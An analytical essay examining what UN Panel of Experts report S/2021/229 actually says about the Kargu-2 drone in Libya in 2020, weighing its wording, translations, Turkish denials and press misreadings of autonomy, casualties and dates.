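# What UN report S/2021/229 says about the Kargu-2 drone in Libya

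## The report and the campaign it describes

S/2021/229 is a 548-page report on the sanctions against Libya, written by six independent experts for the United Nations Security Council and dated 8 March 2021. Most of it deals with smuggled arms, illicit fuel, frozen assets and abuses against civilians and migrants. It is best known for two paragraphs, 63 and 64, about the fighting in western Libya in 2020. The experts wrote that drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", hunted down supply convoys and retreating forces. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it strikes. News outlets reported on the passage in late May 2021, and many readers have since taken it as the first known case of a machine attacking people without an order from a human.

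How much weight two paragraphs can bear depends on their wording, but also on the kind of document they come from.

### The Panel and the embargo

In February 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Libya in resolution 1970. Every UN member state must prevent the direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer of arms to the country. The ban covers weapons and ammunition, military vehicles, paramilitary equipment, spare parts and armed mercenaries, and it also applies to arms leaving Libya. The Council has since loosened some of the restrictions. For instance, a state may send weapons to help the Libyan government with security or disarmament if the Council's sanctions committee approves beforehand.

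The Council created the Panel of Experts (the Panel) a few weeks later, in resolution 1973, to investigate how states were complying. The UN Secretary-General appoints its members in consultation with the sanctions committee. They work as individual specialists and do not speak for their governments or the Council.

The Panel sent its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) to the committee on 18 February 2021, and the committee considered it on 5 March. On 8 March the six experts wrote to the Council's president, asking the Council to issue their letter and the report as an official document. The UN library catalogues both under the letter's title, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The text was public by 24 March, when European Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts criticise effectiveness of Libya arms embargo & sanctions* (2021) summarised it,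 beginning with the report's finding that the embargo "remains totally ineffective".

A Council document number does not mean that the Council agrees with the contents. The Council did not vote on paragraphs 63 and 64 or adopt them as its own finding. They contain what six experts reported to the UN's members, so "the UN says" is an imprecise way to introduce them.

The Panel's mandate was to work out who was breaking the embargo, and a Kargu-2 delivered without the committee's approval is a breach whether a soldier or software picks its targets. Some states had sent military assets into Libya with the Tripoli government's approval, under a later resolution that urges countries to fight terrorism, but the Panel held that the embargo takes precedence. The Panel therefore had good reason to establish that the drone was in Libya and who had sent it, but much less reason to establish what mode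 it was flying in.

### From stalemate to retreat

Khalifa Haftar, a commander whose power base is in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli on 4 April 2019. The UN-recognised Government of National Accord held the capital. The Panel calls the two camps the Government of National Accord Affiliated Forces (GNA-AF) and the Haftar Affiliated Forces (HAF). It uses HAF to cover both Haftar's own Libyan National Army and the Libyan and foreign armed groups on the same side.

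By the Panel's account, the two sides were in a stalemate at the end of 2019. HAF controlled the access routes into Tripoli, and its jets, attack helicopters and Wing Loong II armed drones gave it the advantage in the air over most of the country. GNA-AF held the cities of Tripoli and Misratah. For air strikes it had only the Bayraktar TB-2, a Turkish unmanned combat aerial vehicle (UCAV), an armed drone that a remote crew normally flies. HAF could attack the TB-2s at their airports, and it easily shot them down in flight with the Pantsir S-1, a vehicle-mounted air defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied.

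Turkey then signed a security and military agreement with the Tripoli government on 27 November 2019 and soon afterwards stationed frigates off the coast, with missiles that covered the western shoreline. Hawk surface-to-air missiles protected the airports at Tripoli and Misratah, and short-range guns protected other important sites. By early 2020 HAF had lost its advantage in the air, and Turkey could build up equipment in western Libya unchallenged. Turkish advisers also introduced professional staff work, setting objectives in phases and assigning forces to each. GNA-AF could now react faster than HAF, where every military decision needed approval from the top.

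On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive called Operation Peace Storm. GNA-AF regained the western coast in April and pushed HAF away from the outskirts of Tripoli by early June. By July the front had moved to Sirte and Jufrah, in the centre of the country. It stopped there because MiG-29 and Su-24 combat aircraft had arrived in May to support HAF, and Russian private military companies were operating Pantsirs. The UN mission in Libya announced a ceasefire on 23 October.

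The Panel called Turkey's advanced military technology "a decisive element" in HAF's defeat in the west. It was referring to a long list of equipment, including frigates, electronic jammers, self-propelled howitzers, rocket launchers and the TB-2s. The Kargu-2 appears late in the Panel's narrative, after HAF had lost control of the air and GNA-AF had broken out of Tripoli. The Panel does not say that the outcome of the campaign depended on autonomous weapons, although it thought they made the retreat a good deal worse for HAF.

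### Page 17 of 548

The passage is in the section "Impact on conflict dynamics" (paragraphs 60 to 65), part of the chapter on the arms embargo. In the section's first sentence, the experts present the change in the course of the war as an illustration of the effects of repeated embargo breaches. Paragraphs 63 and 64, both on page 17, are part of an argument about arms deliveries, and in them the experts describe the war in general terms without setting out individual attacks.

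The Kargu-2 also appears in a table of transfers to GNA-AF, one of 25 entries ranging from frigates to abseiling lessons. The Panel describes it there only as a "loitering munition" and names Turkey as responsible. A one-page annex illustrates the drone. The report's summary mentions neither drones nor autonomy.

None of the report's 12 recommendations concerns autonomous weapons. The first would let the sanctions committee list aircraft and ban them from landing or overflying. Others concern oil smuggling, migrants in detention, the killing of 30 migrants at Mizdah and, above all, the frozen assets of the Libyan Investment Authority.

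The Kargu-2 passage's absence from the summary is only weak evidence that the experts did not think they had documented a historic first. The Panel's recommendations had to be about the Libya sanctions, so a proposal on autonomous weapons in general would have been outside its remit. The passage's placement is better evidence of how closely the Panel looked at the question than of what it believed.

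### The Kargu-2 as its maker advertised it

STM, a Turkish defence company, makes the Kargu, a four-rotor drone that one soldier can carry and operate. It is roughly 60 centimetres across and weighs about seven kilograms. STM's recent material drops the "2" from the name, which makes it easy to confuse generations of the product.

The Kargu 2 was first shown at an arms fair in 2017. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) gives its range as 5 kilometres and its endurance as 10 minutes, and describes surveillance and reconnaissance in "autonomous or manual modes". MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), a fuller sales text from before the Libyan campaign, describes a drone that could respond to stationary or moving targets, such as vehicles or persons, using onboard image processing and machine learning. It also lists several warhead configurations and an "autonomous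 and precise hit". sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), published that November, just after the campaign, gives nearly the same description and adds that the Turkish armed forces had the drone in their inventory.

"Autonomous" could mean that the drone searches an area, decides that something is a target and attacks it, or that an operator marks a target on a screen and the drone then tracks it and steers its own final dive. The phrase "autonomous and precise hit" fits both meanings. STM's promotional film of August 2020 shows the second, with a person selecting the target and starting the attack before the drone dives. The company's chief executive, Murat Ikinci, also spoke in 2020 of facial recognition and swarms, which suggests the first, but STM had not publicly shown a Kargu choosing a target on its own. The advertised features also included aborting a mission in flight,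 which only works while the operator still has a link to the drone.

Later the company became much more definite. In an undated brochure, STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, whose file number suggests August 2021, full autonomy is a property of navigation, while the strike is "fully performed by the operator", which STM presents as keeping a human in the loop. The same sentence stands on the company's product page, STM's *KARGU*. If the file number is a good guide, the brochure came out within three months of the worldwide headlines about Libya. STM may have been correcting a misunderstanding, or it may have been protecting its export business; the timing fits both. Either way, this is weak evidence about how the drone worked in early 2020. (In the newest brochure, also titled *KARGU*, the sentence about the operator is missing from the main description. That could be no more than editing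 for length.)

The hardware has changed as well. Janes, the defence publisher, lists the current model with a flight time of more than 30 minutes and a range of 10 kilometres, two to three times the figures from 2017. A Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020 probably had a flight time and range somewhere between the two. STM announced in *Second Export Success of KARGU with Armour-Piercing Warhead* (2025) that it had integrated an armour-piercing charge only the year before, and that more than ten countries were using the drone with anti-personnel warheads. The 2020 model therefore most likely carried a charge meant for people and unarmoured targets, which is better suited to retreating troops and supply trucks than to the tanks that HAF also had in the field. The newest brochure also mentions a seeker for radio-frequency signals, but the drones in Libya may not have had one.

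### Loitering munitions and lethal autonomous weapons

A loitering munition is an expendable drone with a built-in warhead that waits over an area until there is something to hit. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), distinguishes between loitering munitions that rely on an operator on the ground to locate the target and those that use automated onboard sensors. Such weapons go back to the 1980s, and some have long been able to attack without an operator choosing the target, at least against equipment. For example, the Israeli Harpy, which is also in the Panel's table of transfers, homes in on radar emissions by itself. Calling the Kargu-2 a loitering munition therefore doesn't establish whether an operator or the drone picks the target.

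"Lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS) broadly means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. But the term had no agreed definition when the Panel used it in 2021, and the Panel did not supply one. It only spelled out the abbreviation in a list.

States have since moved closer to a shared definition. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and a group of governmental experts does the detailed work. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, still found no universally accepted definition, but it recorded wording the group had provisionally agreed in November 2024. That version covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a firmer text by consensus. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing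 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published in EJIL: Talk!, explains that the system must now be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text.

As of late 2026 there is an agreed description, and UNODA's statement that no common definition exists looks out of date. The description is not a legal definition in force, because it is part of an expert group's report and the treaty's members met in November without turning it into law. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states settled for a decision to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status.

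The new description would not decide the Libyan case anyway, because it is based on what a weapon can do. Sari points out how far that widens its scope. The Kargu-2 would qualify if its software could find and choose a human target, even if an operator had chosen every target it ever struck, but not if the software could only follow a target that someone had already marked, however independently the drone flew. Determining which it could do takes technical knowledge of the 2020 model, which STM's advertising does not provide. Even if the drone met the description, a person might have been in control on the day, so any claim that it attacked someone autonomously in Libya has to rest on what the Panel wrote about how the weapons operated, mainly one sentence in paragraph 63.

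## Does the passage say that weapons attacked without an operator?

Only two sentences in paragraph 63 bear on whether weapons attacked without an operator. The Panel first writes that drones or lethal autonomous weapons "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating HAF. It then writes that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and calls this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

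On a strict reading, the Panel reported that weapons with an autonomous capability were used in the fighting, but not that any of them chose its own target. The passage can also reasonably be read as saying that some did, and the word "find" supports that reading.

### Three readings

Much of the press in May and June 2021 took the passage to mean that autonomous weapons had attacked people. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by saying that a drone that can select targets on its own "attacked soldiers", and only then adds "If confirmed". Aviation Week's headline said the drones attacked "In Autonomous Mode", but the text below it was hedged. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* hedged in the headline but added that the drones did so "without being instructed to". The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway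 unnoticed* attributes the words "autonomous mode" to the Panel, but they are not in paragraph 63.

The headlines were imprecise, but a decent argument supports them. The second sentence begins "The lethal autonomous weapons systems", where "the" refers to the weapons that had just attacked HAF. The Panel then describes how those weapons were programmed at the time, which would be odd to mention if nobody had used them that way. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had helped set off the coverage, told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that the attack involved machine learning.

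That interview is in James Vincent's article of 3 June 2021, which Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* excerpts for a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Vincent preferred a second reading, that the Panel reported a capability, and wrote that "whether the attacks took place without connectivity is unclear". Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, told him that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "But we don't necessarily know if it was." In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, wrote of "a possible use" of autonomous weapons. Even Kallenborn said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that the weapon can attack people autonomously but that nobody knows whether it did.

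This reading needs no assumptions about what the experts left unsaid. Nasu's "possible use" is a little too weak, though, if it means that the weapons may not have been there, because the Panel had no doubt that they were.

The third reading, from Turkey, is that Kargu-2s flew in Libya and people chose the targets. It is more a rival account of events than an interpretation of the text. It is appealing because the people who hold it might know what happened.

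### "Hunted down and remotely engaged"

The Panel describes the targets as "Logistics convoys and retreating HAF". These must include people, since trucks have drivers and a retreating force consists largely of soldiers. They also include vehicles and guns, which the Panel does not separate from the people. *Kargu-2 debate raises awareness of autonomous weapons*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, describes the targets only as soldiers and the Kargu-2 as the only attacker.

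The Panel also uses "hunted down" for the remotely piloted UCAVs, so the verb can't imply that no human was involved, even though it sounds like a machine searching by itself.

"Remotely" is no more help. It can mean "by remote control", and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, may have understood it that way when it listed a Kargu-2 as "Allegedly Remotely Used" against soldiers. It can also mean "from far away", which is just as true of a drone with no operator. Elsewhere in the section the Panel writes of "remote air attacks" and "Remote air technology", apparently meaning unmanned aircraft in general. (Axios replaced the word with an ellipsis, which removed the one hint of an operator from its quotation.)

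The Panel describes the attackers as "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". It probably means that some attacks came from one kind of weapon and some from the other, because it writes in paragraph 64 that UCAVs "and" autonomous weapons harassed the retreating units. Read strictly, though, the sentence would also be true if TB-2s had carried out every attack. The Panel did not match any convoy or unit with a weapon, so nobody can use this sentence to attribute a particular attack to a Kargu-2.

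Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* reposts a story from the technology site CNET that quotes the sentence without the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" and without an ellipsis to mark the cut. Anyone who read only that version would think the Panel had blamed autonomous weapons for all the attacks.

The phrase "such as the STM Kargu-2" presents the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous weapon. The "other loitering munitions" at the end of the sentence could be further examples or a separate group of weapons used in the attacks. Either way, "other" implies that the Kargu-2 is a loitering munition too, which is also what the UN Panel of Experts on Libya calls it in its table of arms transfers and in the title of annex 30.

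McDonald told The Verge that some people call loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons and others just call them loitering munitions. The Panel may have belonged to the first group, so its use of the term is poor evidence that it had established how the drones behaved in Libya.

The Panel's next sentence describes the whole class, so it matters which weapons the class includes. The table of transfers to GNA-AF lists one other loitering munition, the Harpy, which can wait up to nine hours for an enemy radar to switch on. "Fire, forget and find" fits the Harpy very well, and the Harpy does not need software that recognises a person. If the Panel was thinking of both weapons, the description may be more accurate for the Harpy than for the Kargu-2. But the Panel named only the Kargu-2, so it presumably meant the sentence to cover that weapon.

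### "Without requiring data connectivity"

The Panel did not explain who programmed the weapons, or when. STM's engineers may have written the software to work offline, or a soldier may have selected a mode before a particular flight. We could learn much about a particular attack only from the soldier's choice of mode.

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that also appeared in Defense One (2021), discusses the word "programmed". It argues that programming a drone for a mission is itself "a form of human control". That is true, but it doesn't rule out an autonomous attack, because somebody has to program every autonomous weapon. In an August 2021 statement that Rešlová also excerpts, the ICRC describes such a weapon as one that a person activates without choosing "the specific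 target, nor the precise time or place" of the strike.

The Panel claims that the programming let the weapon work without its radio link. Suppose two operators each launch a Kargu-2 towards the same road, and both lose contact a minute later.

- The first operator knows of a fuel truck parked at a crossroads 3 kilometres away, and stored its position and picture before launch. The drone flies to the crossroads, matches the picture and dives.
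- The second operator has not seen any truck. Before launch, this operator marked out a stretch of road and set the drone to attack vehicles. The drone flies along the road until its software classifies something as a truck, and then it dives.

Both drones attack without data connectivity, so the Panel's words are accurate for both. But a person chose the first truck, while nobody had looked at the second. Without the link, the operator can no longer watch the attack or call it off. The operator may have picked the target earlier, though, so the loss of the link doesn't show who picked it.

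The contrast is less clear when the target is moving. STM lists the current Kargu's cruising speed as 20 metres per second, so it would take two and a half minutes to fly 3 kilometres. A truck driving at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 2 kilometres in that time. The drone would have to search for the truck on arrival and might select a different one. Convoys and retreating troops are often moving, so choosing the target before launch would have worked less well against them than against parked vehicles.

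An operator can avoid this problem by selecting the truck once the drone is overhead, as in STM's promotional film. If the link then drops, the drone can finish the dive by itself. The Panel's wording is also compatible with this kind of attack.

"Without requiring" is also weaker than "without", because a drone that doesn't need a link to its operator may still have one, and the operator may be watching throughout. People on the ground would struggle to tell the difference. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* adds that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could assert that they were fully autonomous.

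### "Fire, forget and find"

With a typical fire-and-forget missile, the gunner finds a tank, locks the seeker onto it, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. The Panel's phrase adds "find" after "fire" and "forget", so in its ordinary sense it describes a weapon that searches for its target after launch, like the second drone in the example above. The word "find" is the best support in paragraph 63 for the press's reading, much better than "hunted down" or the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

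The American broadcaster NPR left out "find" when it paraphrased "fire, forget and find". Its story *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, carried by the San Diego station KPBS, explains that the phrase means a weapon that "once fired can guide itself to its target". This describes only fire and forget, in which the weapon already has a target and just needs to reach it. Despite the headline, guided missiles have done this for decades.

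It is unclear whether "find" means that the drones searched for their own targets. The Panel introduced "fire, forget and find" with "in effect", which presents the phrase as a summary of the preceding words about weapons programmed to attack without a link. If the experts inferred "find" from the lack of a link, they made a mistake, since the first drone in the example also attacks without a link but does not look for its own target. Alternatively, a source may have told them that the drones searched for targets, and they shortened this to a catchphrase. The word "true" is weak evidence for the second explanation, because it suggests a contrast with weapons that only partly fit the description.

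The quotation marks don't settle the question either. They may show that the experts were repeating someone's words, or just that they knew the phrase was informal. The Panel did not attribute the phrase to anyone. No earlier use is known, and the uses that are easy to find all quote this report, although an older sales brochure or military article could well contain it. The origin would matter because a salesman's slogan deserves less trust than a description from somebody who had watched the drones in use.

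Finally, the Panel calls "fire, forget and find" a "capability", and forces do not use every capability they have. If "find" is meant literally, the Panel thought that these weapons could locate their own targets, and it had just written that such weapons took part in attacks on HAF. It did not write that they located their own targets in those attacks, though many readers naturally inferred this.

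### The French, Spanish and Russian versions

The report's original language is English, and UN translators had to decide what the catchphrase meant. They reached different answers.

| Version | End of the second sentence | Literal English |
|---|---|---|
| French | "étaient donc réellement en mode d'autoguidage automatique" | were therefore really in automatic homing mode |
| Spanish | "en efecto, una verdadera capacidad de 'disparar, olvidar y encontrar'" | indeed, a true capability to "fire, forget and find" |
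| Russian | "по сути, это было полноценное применение механизма автономного режима наведения" | in essence, this was a full use of an autonomous guidance mode |

The English text describes a capability, while the United Nations' French text (2021) describes a mode that the weapons were actually in, and its Russian text describes the capability being used. Both translations therefore suggest more strongly than the English that the autonomous function was switched on. But they also omit "find" and mention only guidance, as NPR did, so they are weaker evidence that the weapons chose their targets. The Spanish text is the closest to the English. Its one error is "en efecto", which normally means "indeed" and makes a hedged summary read like a confirmation.

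All three versions keep the "or" between UCAVs and autonomous weapons. The Russian case endings also resolve the ambiguity at the end of the first sentence by making "other loitering munitions" another group of attackers, alongside the UCAVs and the autonomous weapons.

The translations are not additional evidence about Libya. The translators presumably had only the English text, and they made plain errors nearby. They rendered GNA-AF's breakout from Tripoli as a withdrawal ("retirada") in the Spanish paragraph 63, and the stalemate of late 2019 as a tactical change in the French paragraph 60. The translations do show how easily a professional reader can read "could" as "did". A diplomat who relied on the French or Russian text received a firmer claim of autonomous operation than the Panel had made.

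### The Turkish denial

The most specific denial is in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). Anonymous Turkish military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times, but said that the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. The confirmation is more credible than the denial, because the sources were admitting to the use of a weapon that the Panel had listed as an embargo breach. Turkey would have wanted people to believe the denial whether or not it was true.

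Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM also denied it. According to the EurAsian Times, which cites an interview in Nikkei Asia, the chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that a strike requires "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel it until the drone attacks. By his account, the drone uses autonomy to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. "Autonomous technologies are advancing so fast, but we are not there yet," he said.

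Güleryüz may have conceded more than he intended, because a drone that can tell a person from an animal already has part of what it needs to find a human target. It would still need software that lets it strike without an operator pressing the button, and he denied that STM's drone worked that way.

İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, says in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field such a capability but engages only targets it has identified with complete certainty. He adds that a human controls even the flight to the target. This contradicts the military sources and STM, who both described the navigation as autonomous. In all three accounts, a human orders the strike.

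The denials are more compatible with paragraph 63 than the headlines suggested. An operator could have chosen every target and pressed the button for every attack, using drones that could finish a dive after losing their link. The Panel's statement about data connectivity would then be correct, and the word "find" would either be an exaggeration or describe a capability that nobody used. But if the drones routinely flew with no link at all, Güleryüz's operator could not have cancelled an attack, and the sources' operators could not have made a final decision over the target.

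Demir's assurance also applies only to the Turkish armed forces, whose procedures he was describing. The Panel said that Turkish personnel ran the signals intelligence in this campaign, but it did not say who operated the Kargu-2s. If Turkey had given the drones to Libyan or Syrian fighters on the GNA-AF side, we could infer little from Turkish rules of engagement about how those fighters used them.

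## What the text says about casualties and dates

The Panel did not report in either paragraph that a Kargu-2 killed or wounded anyone. According to paragraph 63, the weapons "remotely engaged", or attacked, convoys and retreating troops, but the Panel did not specify what they hit. Paragraph 64 contains the word "casualties", which almost certainly refers to air defence vehicles, though at least one widely read article took it to mean soldiers.

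### Paragraph 64

According to the Panel, GNA-AF's new technology gave its ground units more firepower and a better picture of the battlefield, and they slowly wore HAF down. HAF's units were "neither trained nor motivated" to defend themselves against this technology and "usually retreated in disarray". As they retreated, UCAVs and lethal autonomous weapons subjected them to "continual harassment".

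"Harassment" is a mild word for attacks with explosives. Armies use harassing fire to keep troops from resting, slow them down and lower their morale, which it can do while killing few people. The Panel may have meant the word more loosely. In either case, "continual" describes how often the drones attacked, not the results of the attacks.

In the next clause, the Panel reports that UCAVs and autonomous weapons proved "a highly effective combination" against the Pantsir S-1. This is the only specific success that the Panel credits to autonomous weapons in the two paragraphs, and it was against vehicles. A few months earlier, the Pantsirs had easily shot down the TB-2s. The Panel does not explain how the two kinds of drone worked together or which of them destroyed the Pantsirs.

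In the sentence that has caused the trouble, the Panel then writes that "these suffered significant casualties", and that this happened even when HAF tried to get around GNA-AF's jamming by using them in a "passive electro-optical role".

"These" should refer to the Pantsirs, which the Panel has just mentioned, because the rest of the sentence fits nothing else. A Pantsir normally finds aircraft by radar, which an enemy can jam. In a passive electro-optical role, its crew switches the radar off and tracks targets through cameras instead. That description doesn't fit retreating infantry. GNA-AF's drones do carry cameras, but GNA-AF had no reason to use them passively to avoid its own side's jamming. In the next sentence, the Panel takes the Pantsir threat to have been "negated", which also makes most sense if HAF had just lost the Pantsirs.

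"Casualties" is still an odd choice of word. In the next paragraph the Panel describes "casualty avoidance" as a priority for both sides, and there it clearly means people. Soldiers do sometimes call wrecked vehicles casualties. The experts may also have been thinking of the crews, because a strike that destroys a Pantsir is likely to kill or injure the people inside. If so, this is the closest the passage comes to reporting deaths, but a TB-2 could have caused them as easily as a Kargu-2.

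### How the casualties became soldiers

James Vincent's article in The Verge, which was more careful than most about autonomy, has HAF itself suffering "significant casualties" as a result of the harassment. Rešlová's casebook prints the article below the Panel's own paragraphs, so anyone can compare the two. Vincent quoted the words about harassment and went straight on to the casualties, skipping the Pantsirs in between. In a loose sense he was right, because HAF did lose the Pantsirs. But a reader who sees the phrase directly after "retreating forces" will picture dead and wounded men. (Vincent added that the report does not say outright that autonomous robots killed people.)

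George Mason University went further and wrote that, according to the UN, the Kargu-2 had contributed to the casualties in "the 2020 attack". The Panel did not identify one particular attack or report any human casualties from it. The university may have made the same mistake as Vincent, or copied it. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) said that the report did not specify whether there were any casualties, which is true of human casualties.

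The UN's translators also disagreed about what the pronoun refers to. The French version, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Rapport final du Groupe d'experts sur la Libye* (2021), has "Ces forces ont perdu un grand nombre de combattants", or "these forces lost a large number of fighters". Fighters have no electro-optical role, so the translator had to introduce a new subject, "ces systèmes" ("these systems"), in the second half of the sentence. That change of subject is a good sign that the first half is mistranslated.

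The UN's Spanish text reads "Esos misiles sufrieron importantes bajas", in which "those missiles" suffered the losses. The Russian text is the clearest of the three and reads "Эти комплексы получили существенные повреждения", meaning that these systems took substantial damage. This is slightly weaker than the English, because a crew can sometimes repair a damaged vehicle.

So two of the three translators took the sentence to be about the Pantsirs. Even in the French version, the Panel does not appear to say that Kargu-2s killed the lost fighters.

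### Can we infer that people died?

The attacks probably caused casualties. Hitoshi Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes the Kargu-2 as an anti-personnel weapon that detonates an explosive charge close to its target. The Panel describes weapons of this kind attacking trucks with drivers in them and disorganised troops who had "no real protection" from the air. If the attacks really were continual, it would be surprising if nobody was hurt. Axios made a similar inference, reporting that deaths were unconfirmed but that the experts "imply they likely were" the outcome.

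This is an inference from what such weapons usually do to people in the open. It does not draw on a report of any particular strike, so it gets weaker as the claim gets more specific:

- *Drones of some kind killed people during the retreat.* This is close to certain, given the TB-2s.

- *A Kargu-2 killed someone.* This is plausible, but the Panel did not say how many Kargu-2s flew or whether any of them hit anything, and the "or" in paragraph 63 leaves open which weapon attacked whom. Jack McDonald also pointed out, as Vincent reports, that the fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder still to attribute casualties to one system.

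- *A Kargu-2 killed someone whom no human had chosen as a target.* For this we would also need to know what mode the drone was in.

Zachary Kallenborn told The New York Times that it was unclear whether the drone had harmed anyone while acting autonomously, but that the report "heavily implies, but does not state, that it did". "Heavily implies" seems too strong, because the Panel implies that the attacks did damage and suggests that the weapons could find their own targets, but does not connect the two. According to KPBS, Ulrike Franke, a drone specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, questioned whether the autonomous weapon had caused any casualties.

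It is reasonable to believe that a Kargu-2 killed somebody in Libya. But the Panel is not a source for it.

### When the attacks happened

The only date in paragraphs 63 and 64 is 27 March 2020, when the prime minister announced Operation Peace Storm. The Panel then describes the offensive along the coast, the mobile air defences, a war of attrition and the breakout from Tripoli. The attacks on convoys and retreating troops come "subsequently". It gives no date for them, but HAF's retreat ran from April, on the western coast, to early June, around Tripoli. Other parts of the report add three dates from the later weeks:

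- 18 May: HAF withdraws from the Watiyah air base and leaves a nearly intact Pantsir behind.
- 27 May: the Panel's date for identifying the transfer of the Kargu-2.
- 2 to 4 June: heavy fighting at Qasr Bin Ghashir, south of Tripoli, ends with HAF's withdrawal.

The attacks therefore most likely took place between April and June, because for them to have happened in March, the offensive, the breakout and the retreat would all have had to take place within five days. A Kargu-2 might have flown in Libya in March, but the Panel does not describe that.

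The 27 May date is in a table column headed "Date identified", so it is not the date of a delivery or an attack. The Panel could be slow to identify equipment. The same table lists the T-122 Sakarya rocket launchers under 18 July, although, according to paragraph 63, they supported the breakout from Tripoli weeks earlier. The Kargu-2 could also have been in use for some time before it was identified. If the identification was sound, the drone had reached Libya by 27 May.

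### "A March 2020 skirmish"

Most of the press nevertheless put the attack in March. IFLScience's *An autonomous weaponized drone hunted down humans without command for first time* dates it to March 2020, then says that the prime minister ordered Operation Peace Storm on 27 March, "which saw" drones used against HAF. This gives everything that followed the announcement the same date as the announcement itself. Vincent similarly described "an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020", in which GNA forces had already routed Haftar's.

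NPR turned this into "a March 2020 skirmish". Local stations including KPBS and Connecticut Public (2021) ran its story, and bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) uses the same phrase. The CNET story on Slashdot refers to an "incident" in March, and Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) refers to "a battle in March last year". The Daily Star says the world was going into lockdown at the time.

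"Skirmish", "incident" and "battle" all suggest a single event, which distorts the report more than the wrong month does. The Panel wrote about convoys in the plural, units that "usually" retreated and harassment that was "continual". It was summarising weeks of fighting and never described a particular day, though people have been trying to work out what happened on one. Even specialists used the singular. UNIDIR's article has "Libya's UAV Strike" in its title and "the Kargu incident" in its text, and Kallenborn asked whether "one KARGU-2 operator" had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans.

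The Independent gives a different date, citing the experts as saying that the drone "may have been operational since January 2020". Paragraphs 60 to 65 and the table of transfers do not give this date for the Kargu-2, though the table lists several other Turkish deliveries under January 2020, including air defence guns and frigates. The newspaper might have applied the date of one of these deliveries to the drone, meant the drone's entry into Turkish service, or taken the date from the annex on the Kargu-2. Without a clearer source, January 2020 can't be treated as the date the drone arrived in Libya, let alone the date of an attack.

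### What the Panel could report when it had the details

For comparison, paragraphs 54 and 55 of the report describe two individual attacks, which the Panel introduces as air strikes.

| | Tripoli military academy (para. 54) | Qasr Bin Ghashir (para. 55) | Attacks on retreating HAF (paras. 63–64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 January 2020 | 3 June 2020, about 10 p.m. | Some time after 27 March 2020 |
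| Place | The academy | In or close to people's homes | No specific location |
| Number of attacks | One air strike | "a high number of explosive attacks" in the area | Not stated |
| Killed | 30 students (26 in other sources) | 17 civilians, 9 of them from one family | Not stated |
| Injured | Many | 16 | Not stated |
| Weapon | Not named in the paragraph | Not identified | UCAVs or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 |
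| Legality | "almost certainly" a violation | No finding | No finding |

The Panel counted the victims of the two air strikes in paragraphs 54 and 55 but did not name the weapon used. Those paragraphs are in a section on violations of humanitarian and human rights law, which focuses mainly on victims. The account of the retreat is in the embargo chapter, which focuses mainly on weapons, and it names the weapon but does not mention victims.

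The report's lack of a death toll is only weak evidence that nobody died, because the Panel had no particular reason to count dead HAF fighters. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets unless they are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, so their deaths would not normally have belonged in the section on violations.

Some of the attacks might still have been unlawful. Nasu notes that the Panel recorded violations elsewhere in the report but did not say whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 unlawfully. He worries about people the law protects even during a retreat. Image recognition might detect that a soldier has dropped a weapon, but it could easily miss that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries. In his view, a commander who uses a drone knowing that it cannot spare such people may in effect be ordering that no quarter be given, which is a war crime.

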